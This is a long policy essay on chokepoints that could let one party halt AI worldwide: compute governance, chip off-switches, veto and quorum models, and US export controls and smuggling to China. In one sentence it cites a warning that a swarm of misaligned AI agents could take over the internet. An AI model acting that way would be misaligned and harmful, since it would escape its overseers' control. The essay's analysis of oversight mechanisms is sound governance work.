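# Chokepoints that let a single cautious party halt AI systems everywhere

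## What one party would need to stop AI everywhere

Companies, universities and governments in several countries build and run advanced AI systems, and none of them can stop the others. Suppose ten actors can each run such a system. If one becomes worried and switches its system off, the other nine can keep theirs running. AI stops everywhere only if all ten decide to stop, so the outcome depends on the actor that is least worried.

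Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but it has dropped that promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic is competing with those developers and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning holds regardless of who presents it. Anthropic has since held back some training, as Lotz (2026) reported for the news site Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, but the delay did not bind other developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sets out three steps for slowing AI down. A company can take only the first alone, which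 is to let outside evaluators work inside it. The other two need agreement across the industry and between governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

One party could stop the other nine only by controlling something they all need. A chokepoint is an input or service that AI systems need, that few parties supply, and that a supplier or its government can withhold. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which used public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations, uses the word in much the same way, for places where a few actors control the flow of assets. It treats chokepoints as a weakness of the industry because a local failure there can spread to the whole system, which is also why they are useful to anyone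 who wants to be able to stop AI.

A halt stops the training of AI systems, their operation, or both. A veto holder is a party whose refusal alone would cause a halt. A false halt is one that a veto holder orders when the danger is not real or not serious enough to justify halting.

### Training a model and running it

To train a model, software adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, over weeks or months until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Only the weights carry over from training to inference, so anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Both stages use AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations large models require. Most are GPUs, which began as graphics processors. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, usually counted in operations.

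A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. In July 2026 the chipmaker AMD described running one instance of the model Kimi K3, which has about 1.56 terabytes of weights, on eight of its GPUs. AMD was not aiming for peak performance, so the example shows how few chips can hold one working copy but gives little indication of how many people that copy could serve.

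At eight chips per copy, a training cluster of 100,000 chips could hold 12,500 such copies if its chips had as much memory as AMD's. If an authority shut down 99 per cent of the cluster, a training run of the original size would be impossible there, but the remaining 1,000 chips could still run 125 copies.

Weights are also easy to duplicate. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves intermediate versions. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, meaning that a developer could erase a model but be unable to prove it to a rival. The maker of an open-weight model can no longer switch it off, because anyone can download the weights.

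Open-weight models are close behind the best closed models. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. For hacking skills, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months, and an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. So if every maker of closed models shut down its models tomorrow, the capability still available to the public would fall back only by months.

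Mass use of AI is easier to stop than single copies. Serving many thousands of people takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres, and inference now uses more compute than training; *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about four to one. A party that controlled the large data centres could end most everyday use of AI, though scattered copies would keep running elsewhere. That might be enough if the harm comes from the number of systems at work, but not if a single copy could design a pathogen.

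### Why proposals settled on compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the case for compute that most later proposals adopt. They argued first that compute matters. The amount used to train notable systems had doubled roughly every six months since about 2010, and developers kept paying for more because it reliably produced better models. They also argued that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to a model, and rated each input on four properties.

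| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements by Sastry and colleagues, not measurements, but the reasons for them are concrete. A cluster of 20,000 top chips of that time drew more than 25 megawatts, and large data centres cover the area of several football fields. This makes them hard to hide, though not impossible, and a satellite picture of a building does not show which models run inside. Compute is excludable because it is physical: whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else, and two users cannot have the same calculation time. Published code or data can spread at almost no cost, and the US government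 failed when it tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips also come in countable units with known speeds, unlike talent. The supply chain is narrow too, since one company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, with machines that only ASML knows how to build.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the focus on compute persists because it suits export controls, which forbid sending a technology to certain foreign places or people without a government licence. Officials wanted a single number for how advanced a system was, and compute gave them one. This criticism has some merit, because all four properties concern how easily an authority could control compute, not how much control over AI it would gain by doing so.

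That amount also shrinks with time, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability. Estimates that Barnett collects put the reduction at a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the low end, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. At the high end, it would need fewer than 30 in two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sastry and colleagues, who concede that training becomes cheaper and more decentralised each year, "and consequently somewhat less governable".

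Developers can also shift computing work between training a model and running it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that a smaller model can match a larger one, within limits, by running longer on each problem. This further narrows the gap between open-weight and closed models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) criticizes compute governance for still being "a governance of training", with legal thresholds that ignore what happens when a model runs.

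### Four kinds of chokepoint

The oldest kind of chokepoint is the supply of new chips. A chip designer, a chip manufacturer, a maker of chipmaking equipment, or the government of any of them can block sales. This limits what buyers can build next, but the chips they already own keep running.

An off-switch is a mechanism in a chip, its firmware or a data centre that stops AI work when permission ends. In one version, the chip must keep receiving usage licences, which are signed permissions that each cover a limited time or amount of work. Designers can require a quorum, meaning that several key holders must agree before anyone issues a licence or orders a halt. They can also add location verification, a rough check of where a chip is, for example by measuring how long a signal takes to reach it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025)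 rates the readiness of such in-chip controls "low", its label for ideas that lack even working prototypes. It rates controls applied at the data centre and the tracking of chip shipments "high".

Access to clouds and hosted models is a third chokepoint, because most developers rent their chips. A cloud provider can close a customer's account, and a company that sells the use of its model but keeps the weights on its own servers can do the same. Of the twenty ways of monitoring or restricting inference that Ansari examined, fifteen already rely on technology in commercial use. But Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs its own systems. Providers also cannot cut off an open-weight model running on privately owned chips.

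Legal orders differ from the other chokepoints because the regulator, court or treaty body issuing them holds no input itself. It has to make someone else act, such as a chipmaker, cloud company or developer. It can use all the other chokepoints at once, but only within the limits of its authority.

### Six tests

Whether any of these would let one cautious party stop AI everywhere depends on six questions.

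1. Is the input essential? Large amounts of compute are essential for training the most capable general models. Sastry and colleagues allow that some narrow models could be dangerous with little of it. Access to any one company's hosted model is plainly not essential while others offer something close.

2. Is there no substitute in the time that matters? ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer cut off from them has a long wait. A customer cut off from the best closed model can turn to an open-weight one a few months behind.

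3. Does control reach every user? Most AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres, which sounds reassuring. Barnett points out that the absolute number outside them is what counts. Smuggled chips, or chips in military sites closed to inspectors, could be a small share of the world's total and still suffice for a large training run.

4. Can the holder withdraw the input after delivery? A cloud company can, because it keeps the chips and sells time on them. A company that sells a chip outright gives up the power to exclude along with it, unless an off-switch is built in. Nobody can recall published weights.

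5. Is withdrawal fast enough? The answer depends on how quickly the danger grows. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Someone who shares that fear gains little from a chokepoint that takes several years to bite, as a stop on new chips might.

6. Is the holder free to use its power, or can its own government overrule it? Since October 2022 the US government has barred sales of the most capable AI chips to China, over the objections of chipmakers with business there. A government that can forbid a sale might also find ways to compel one. In that case the veto holder is the government, and the company's own caution matters only as long as officials let it stand.

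## Theoretical models of who decides when someone holds a veto

Economists studying public goods described the position of those ten developers decades ago. A public good benefits everybody, including people who did not help provide it. Economists usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of what each person contributes, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, or X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). A chain works this way if each person looks after one link. Under the best-shot rule, the community gets as much as its largest contributor provides, or X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). This rule fits cases where one success is enough for everyone.

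Restraint in AI follows the weakest-link rule as long as nobody controls something that all developers need. Suppose ten developers agree on how risky AI is but differ in how much risk they accept. The most cautious would stop at a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the least cautious only at 50 per cent. Without a chokepoint, AI stops everywhere only when the risk reaches 50 per cent. If any one of the ten could halt all AI, the most cautious would do so at 1 per cent, and restraint would follow the best-shot rule. This holds whether a halt stops the training of AI systems, their use, or both.

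Hirshleifer remarks that under the weakest-link rule "each individual has a veto on the total to be provided". Any developer can therefore already prevent collective restraint by refusing to take part, whereas a chokepoint gives one party the power to stop AI systems.

The two rules also affect how willing people are to contribute. Hirshleifer showed that a community falls less far short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are simply added together, and further short under the best-shot rule. Someone who neglects a link weakens the whole chain and cannot count on others to make up for it, but when one big effort is enough, everyone has a reason to wait for somebody else to make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction with volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly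 confirmed it. When any one of several veto holders can halt a system, each might see the danger and still hold back, hoping that another would take on the lawsuits and lost sales.

The finding about weakest links seems more hopeful because it suggests that developers might stop together without any chokepoint. Hirshleifer used it to explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their part. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a joint halt by scientists. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines in February 1975. But those scientists agreed that there was a safety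 question to settle first, whereas AI developers disagree about how serious the danger is, and one that kept going while its rivals stopped could expect to profit.

### One holder or several

A single chokepoint gives the decision to whoever holds it, cautious or not. If the holder is the developer that stops only at 50 per cent, AI continues as far as it would have with no chokepoint. If the holder's limit is 10 per cent, AI stops at 10 per cent, and the developer that wanted to stop at 1 per cent can only try to persuade the holder.

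The most cautious party gets its way only if several parties hold chokepoints and each can cause a halt alone. Even then, the decision goes to the most cautious holder. A university that is very worried about AI but controls nothing the others need has no say.

It also matters how the holders are arranged. Suppliers at different stages of a production chain each have a veto over the final product, while suppliers at the same stage can replace one another. ASML and TSMC are at different stages, so either could in time choke off the supply of new leading chips. Rival cloud companies are at the same stage, and cutting off rented computing would take all of them. In Hirshleifer's terms, each stage is as restrained as its least cautious supplier, and the whole chain is as restrained as its most restrained stage:

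restraint = max over stages (min over the suppliers at that stage)

Adding a stage with a single supplier gives one more party the power to halt AI systems. A supplier loses that power when a second one enters its stage.

### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

In the models so far, all the parties agree on the size of the risk. Bostrom and colleagues studied what happens when well-meaning people disagree because each makes honest mistakes. They started from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, when any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, whoever acts tends to be the member who most overestimated its benefits. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it,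 the twentieth goes ahead, and the temperature drops for all of them.

In their model, an initiative has a true value V\*, which nobody knows. Each of N agents forms an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, meaning that F(d) is the chance of an error no larger than d. If the initiative is harmful, so that V\* is negative, a single agent wrongly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V\*). The chance that at least one of them does so is

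P = 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ

Suppose an action's true value is V\* = −1 and the errors in agents' estimates of it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One agent deciding alone mistakenly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten, even though none of them is selfish or biased. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be further above the true value in larger groups.

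If each agent can block an initiative, the agent with the most pessimistic estimate of its value decides whether it goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues describe such cases as "formally equivalent to the original unilateralist curse, with merely the sign reversed". If the initiative is good, with V\* = +1, ten such agents will block it 82 per cent of the time. Their main real-world example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed one that condemned Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks. Some vetoes presumably serve national interests, but others may reflect an honest disagreement about what would help.

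Giving ten parties a veto over AI replaces the risk of the original curse with the risk of its mirror image. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz found the same trade-off inside organisations. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* compares polyarchies, where any one of several people can approve a project, with hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level. Polyarchies accept more bad projects and hierarchies reject more good ones, even if the people in both are equally good judges.

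Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such a position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They call this the principle of conformity. Agents can also reduce the bias by sharing evidence, or by considering what it would imply if their own decision were decisive. A veto changes the outcome only if everyone else wanted to go ahead, so a holder whose veto matters is the most pessimistic of the group and should allow for that. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, each of four agents should go ahead only if they estimate the initiative's value to be above 1, rather than above 0. By symmetry, each of four veto holders should refuse only if their estimate is below −1.

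Another remedy is to let one person decide, chosen by an arbitrary rule such as height. This removes the group's bias, because the tallest member is no more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic. A single chokepoint has the same effect. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that the height rule doesn't protect the group from that one person's mistakes, and a single chokepoint has the same weakness. In their simulated five-agent case, a majority vote came close to the best possible result.

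Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepted the mathematics and asked how often the problem matters. Institutions already deal with much of it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such effects. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gave future AI as an example of all three. The same reasoning about later checks applies to vetoes, since a false halt does less damage if another body can quickly review and lift it.

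A more basic objection is that people acting alone have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), went further, admitting that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to one's group and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people back enough.

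Bostrom and colleagues offer three replies. Successes may be easier to remember than failures. People in the past may have been far too obedient, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Or humanity may have been lucky, since centuries of separate gambles on science could amount to one big bet on innovation that happened to succeed. Readers who commented on the essay also argued that the effects of newer technologies are harder to reverse, so past luck is a poor guide.

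For AI, the historical record does not clearly favour either side. The essay also mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report an attack. Petrov acted alone, but his decision to withhold a report was closer to a veto than to an initiative.

### Ten parties watching for one danger

Suppose ten parties are watching for a danger from AI. If the danger is real, each sees it with probability 0.6. If it is not real, each raises a false alarm with probability 0.05. Assume for now that they judge independently and act on what they see. The outcome depends on how many must want a halt before one happens.

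| Who must want a halt | Chance of a halt if the danger is real | Chance of a false halt if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| At least six | 63% | 0.0003% |
| At least three | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| At least two | 99.8% | 8.6% |
| Any one | 99.99% | 40% |
| One particular holder | 60% | 5% |

If a halt requires all ten parties to agree, the chance that they all see a real danger is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. If any one party can order a halt, the chance that all ten miss a real danger is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. But the chance that a false scare fools none of them, and so causes no halt, is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent. The rows for two, three and six parties come from the binomial formula, which adds up the chances of each possible number of alarms.

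Requiring three parties to agree instead of one lowers the chance of stopping a real danger by 1.2 percentage points and the chance of a false halt by 39 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common real dangers are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If one scare in twenty is real, 88 per cent of halts will be false when any one party can halt, compared with 18 per cent when three must agree. At that rate, letting any one party halt is still better if missing a real danger is more than about 600 times as bad as a false halt. Human extinction is easily that much worse than a one-day pause, but it might not be that much worse than a halt that lasted for years or disabled hospitals.

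### Shared mistakes and second-guessing

Real parties would rarely judge independently, because they would read the same test results and consult many of the same experts. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, they would do no better than one party, and every row of the table would show 60 per cent and 5 per cent.

Even partial overlap causes much of that damage. Suppose the ten share a single judgement half the time and judge separately the other half. If any one can halt, the chance of catching a real danger drops from 99.99 to 80 per cent, and the chance of a false halt drops from 40 to 23 per cent. If three must agree, those chances are 79 and 3.1 per cent. Adding more holders who rely on the same evidence would do little to raise the chance of catching a real danger.

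Shared mistakes are a particular problem for a quorum, which filters out one party's occasional mistake but not evidence that misleads several at once. Suppose that nine false scares out of ten fool nobody, while the tenth, perhaps a convincing forgery, fools each party with probability one half. Each party's false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent overall, but false halts under the three-party rule rise from 1.2 to 9.5 per cent. That is almost as high as the 10 per cent that would result if any one party could order a halt. The 2013 draft by Bostrom and colleagues cites a result by Krishna Ladha that majority voting can tolerate a certain amount of correlation. Still, a quorum whose members use different testers and different sources would be more useful than a larger one whose members share them.

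The example also assumes that parties act on what they see, and clever ones may not. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror who has doubts may reason that a vote to acquit matters only if all the others have voted to convict, and that so many people are probably right. In their model, this reasoning can lead to many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may even convict more innocent people, although requiring unanimity seems to protect them.

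A veto holder could reason the same way. Suppose one of the ten sees a danger. A veto would change the outcome only if the other nine have seen nothing, so the holder considers only that case. On the numbers above, the holder's own alarm multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 12, but nine colleagues who saw nothing divide those odds by about 2,400. If the odds were even at first, the chance that the danger is real is now about 0.5 per cent, and the holder may well decide to say nothing. But if all ten reason like this, nobody's silence shows that they saw nothing, and a danger that six of them noticed could pass without a veto.

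Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) replied to Feddersen and Pesendorfer with an analysis that accounts for mistrials and for jurors talking to each other. Talking is the obvious remedy for veto holders, because a holder who can ask the other nine what they have seen does not need to guess it from their silence.

### Permission that expires

Off-switches based on usage licences reverse the default, because AI stops unless the key holders keep renewing permission. If there are n key holders and a renewal needs k signatures, refusals cause a halt as soon as fewer than k holders are willing to sign. That takes n − k + 1 refusals. With ten holders:

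| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that cause a halt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 |

One refusal is therefore enough to halt the systems only if renewal needs every signature. The three-party rule from the earlier example corresponds to requiring eight signatures out of ten. If a single signature can renew the licence, the systems halt only if all ten holders refuse, so the least cautious holder decides, just as if there were no off-switch.

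When permission expires unless it is renewed, a failure to respond has the same effect as a refusal. Suppose there are ten holders, and each independently misses 1 per cent of renewals because of illness, a lost key or a broken connection. If renewals are weekly and need all ten signatures, the chance of an accidental halt within a year is 99.5 per cent. If they need only eight, the chance is about 0.6 per cent. Longer licences would make accidental halts rarer, but a deliberate refusal would take longer to have any effect.

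A system could instead keep running until a quorum signs an order to halt. If the quorum is three of ten holders, any three can stop the system, just as any three can by refusing when renewal needs eight signatures. The two designs differ when holders can't be reached. An outage that cut off all ten would stop AI if permission expires without renewal, but would make a halt impossible if halting requires signatures.

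The arithmetic does not determine who should hold the keys. Bostrom and colleagues point out that any vote limited to those able to carry out an initiative excludes people who never developed the ability because they thought the initiative was a bad idea. A quorum of AI companies would have this bias, since someone who considered the technology too dangerous to build would not have founded an AI company. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt whether a country that intends to ignore the result should get a vote, but they do not settle either question.

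### How chokepoints form and why people build around them

In these models, the chokepoint already exists. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain where chokepoints come from and why they may not last. Economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has many connections and many services become more useful as more people join. Companies build hubs to save money, and governments later discover that they can use those hubs too. Leaving a hub is hard because a rival has to persuade many users to move at once.

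Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. A small group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a competitor's system. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without access to it was in serious trouble.

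A government can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To shut others out, the government needs physical or legal control over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that can order the hub to act. Much of the internet runs through the United States, which used this position for large-scale surveillance but had no institutions that could make American internet companies cut other countries off. The oil market has so many sellers that no single point of control exists.

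If a hub falls under several governments, they may have to agree before they can use it. The European Union has influence over SWIFT, which is based near Brussels, but could use it to cut others off only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions. The weakest-link rule therefore applied, and the most reluctant member state could prevent SWIFT's use as a chokepoint, even though from outside it looked as if it had a single holder.

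Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as the use of a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. A government that imposes sanctions wants its target to give in, and can then restore access. But a party that halts AI because it thinks AI is dangerous has to cut off everyone, including its own companies and allies, until the danger has passed. Success in bargaining is therefore weak evidence that a government would be willing to order a halt.

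Using a chokepoint also gives others a reason to avoid it. Farrell and Newman argue that countries stay in a network only as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and each use of the hub as a chokepoint adds to the drawbacks. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. When the United States decided to cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers, China's government began to rethink its reliance on foreign chips. After Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT, President Vladimir Putin said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Threats alone can have this effect, since a government that fears being cut off also has reason to prepare.

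In the ten-party example, a sole supplier halts AI 60 per cent of the time when the danger is real. If a second, equally cautious supplier appears, both must refuse to cause a halt, and the figure falls to 36 per cent. If the second supplier exists because customers wanted a source that would never refuse them, the figure falls to zero. How soon a second supplier appears depends on how hard the input is to copy, but false halts speed up the process. If any one of ten parties can stop AI, and 40 per cent of false scares lead to a halt, every user has good reason to pay for a substitute, and the veto may be gone by the time a real danger appears.

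## What chip sales, export controls and smuggling show

The United States has been trying for four years to keep the most capable AI chips out of China. This is the longest real test of a chokepoint in AI, and it gives some idea of how tightly suppliers and their governments control the supply, how many chips get through anyway, and whether China can manage without them.

### Who controls each step

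An AI chip depends on several companies in different countries. The Dutch company ASML builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make processors that its customers have designed. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Nvidia and its rivals design the chips and either sell them or install them in their own data centres.

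| Step | Leading supplier | Alternatives | Home governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML, the only seller | None | Netherlands |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC, about 70% of revenue in 2025 | Samsung, Intel, China's SMIC | Taiwan; South Korea, US, China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, more than half of sales in 2025 | Samsung, Micron | South Korea; US for Micron |
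| AI chip design | Nvidia, about 60% of the world's AI computing power in early 2026 | Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | US; China for Huawei |

TSMC's position in AI is stronger than its overall market share suggests, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on it for their main AI chips. Unlike ASML or TSMC, Nvidia could not cut off the supply of new leading chips by itself, because its customers would turn to its rivals, though they might have to wait a long time. Likewise, SK Hynix has two competitors that make the same kind of memory.

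These companies also answer to governments. The American foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 the US government used it to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese phone and chip company. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea rely on American equipment, so the rule can cover both processors and memory.

Washington has restricted ASML's sales mostly by persuading the Dutch government, which has not let the company ship any EUV machines to China. A bill now before Congress, the MATCH Act, would put more pressure on allies. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the bill would restrict the sale and servicing of equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. An earlier version banned companies such as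 ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened the bill to allow servicing with American permission. ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China.

The American government comes closest to being able to block new leading chips on its own. But export law does not cover sales inside the United States, so the government would need other legal powers to stop American developers from buying chips. Neither Washington nor its allies can order Huawei or SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to stop making AI chips.

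### Four years of tightening and loosening

The first rules, in October 2022, barred exports of chips that exceeded limits on calculating speed and on the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the Commerce Department changed the limits to cover those too. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, the strongest chip that Nvidia could still sell in China, but reversed that decision in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power, if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

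American officials had hoped such sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) concluded that the H200 would help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of compute in the short term, but that the sales did not appear to be changing China's drive to develop its own chips.

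*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November 2026 because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter.

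Washington and Beijing each had, in effect, a veto over the same sale, and both used it. Washington wanted to slow a rival and Beijing wanted to reduce its dependence on one, and neither was acting out of a belief that AI was too dangerous.

American policy has tightened again since then. Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting time on chips in other countries, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on such rentals. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) explains that overseas data centres now need a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. Those already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. If the points are those that American export rules have used since 2023, an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, scores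 just under 16,000, and the limit equals about 760 H100s.

Nvidia has added its own conditions for neoclouds, cloud companies that buy GPUs and rent them out. Neoclouds must now give Nvidia their customer lists before it allocates them any chips. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that foreign cloud companies must also earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. Neoclouds accept such terms because demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeds supply. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia has some influence over chips it has already sold, because a customer that breaks the rules may not get more.

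### What the controls slowed

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The smuggling trade is further evidence of the shortage, since few people would take legal risks and pay a premium for foreign chips if they could buy equally good ones at home.

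The controls did not keep Chinese models far behind. American government testers rated GLM-5.2 about level with an OpenAI model released six months earlier. Its developer, Zhipu, is a Beijing company that has been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025. Without the controls, Zhipu and its competitors might have caught up completely or taken the lead. The controls made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but Chinese developers have had access to American chips throughout. They bought some before the rules changed, and others they bought under licence, rented abroad or obtained from smugglers. It is therefore unclear how well they would have done with Chinese chips alone.

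China's chip production has grown but remains well behind. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Without EUV machines, SMIC has had to get more out of older equipment. By late 2025 it was making phone chips with a process more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation but less advanced than TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which dates from 2020. Chinese engineers had also built a prototype EUV machine, which produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

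Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports suggests that it either now thinks Chinese companies can manage without them or is willing to accept slower progress in exchange for independence. Continued smuggling fits the second explanation better. In either case, the offer of better American chips came too late to change China's plans, as one would expect from Farrell and Newman's argument about networks.

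### How many chips got through

The best-known estimate for a single year is 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024. This estimate is very uncertain. It is the median from a model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the model's results ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from the Center for AI Safety, repeats the median without the range and values the chips at $5 billion to $7 billion.

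In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites a more recent estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 together. The figure appears in an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Tavenner equates it to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. This total and the estimate of 140,000 for 2024 may come from different models, so subtracting one from the other gives an unreliable figure for 2025. The result would be more than 310,000 chips, which would mean that smuggling more than doubled.

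Feldgoise explains why estimates of chip smuggling are uncertain. Indictments and investigative journalism have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and Epoch AI built statistical models to estimate how much smuggling has gone undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if half of the smuggling is hidden and ten times if 90 per cent is, so two analysts who agree on every known case could still produce estimates that differ by a factor of five.

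Trade records also suggest that the flow is large. For *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), the research group C4ADS studied Chinese government records, trade data and company ownership, and concluded that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China despite years of controls. One importer in the report, already under American scrutiny, had brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips. That is close to the low estimate for the value of all chips smuggled in 2024, though some of its imports may have been legal.

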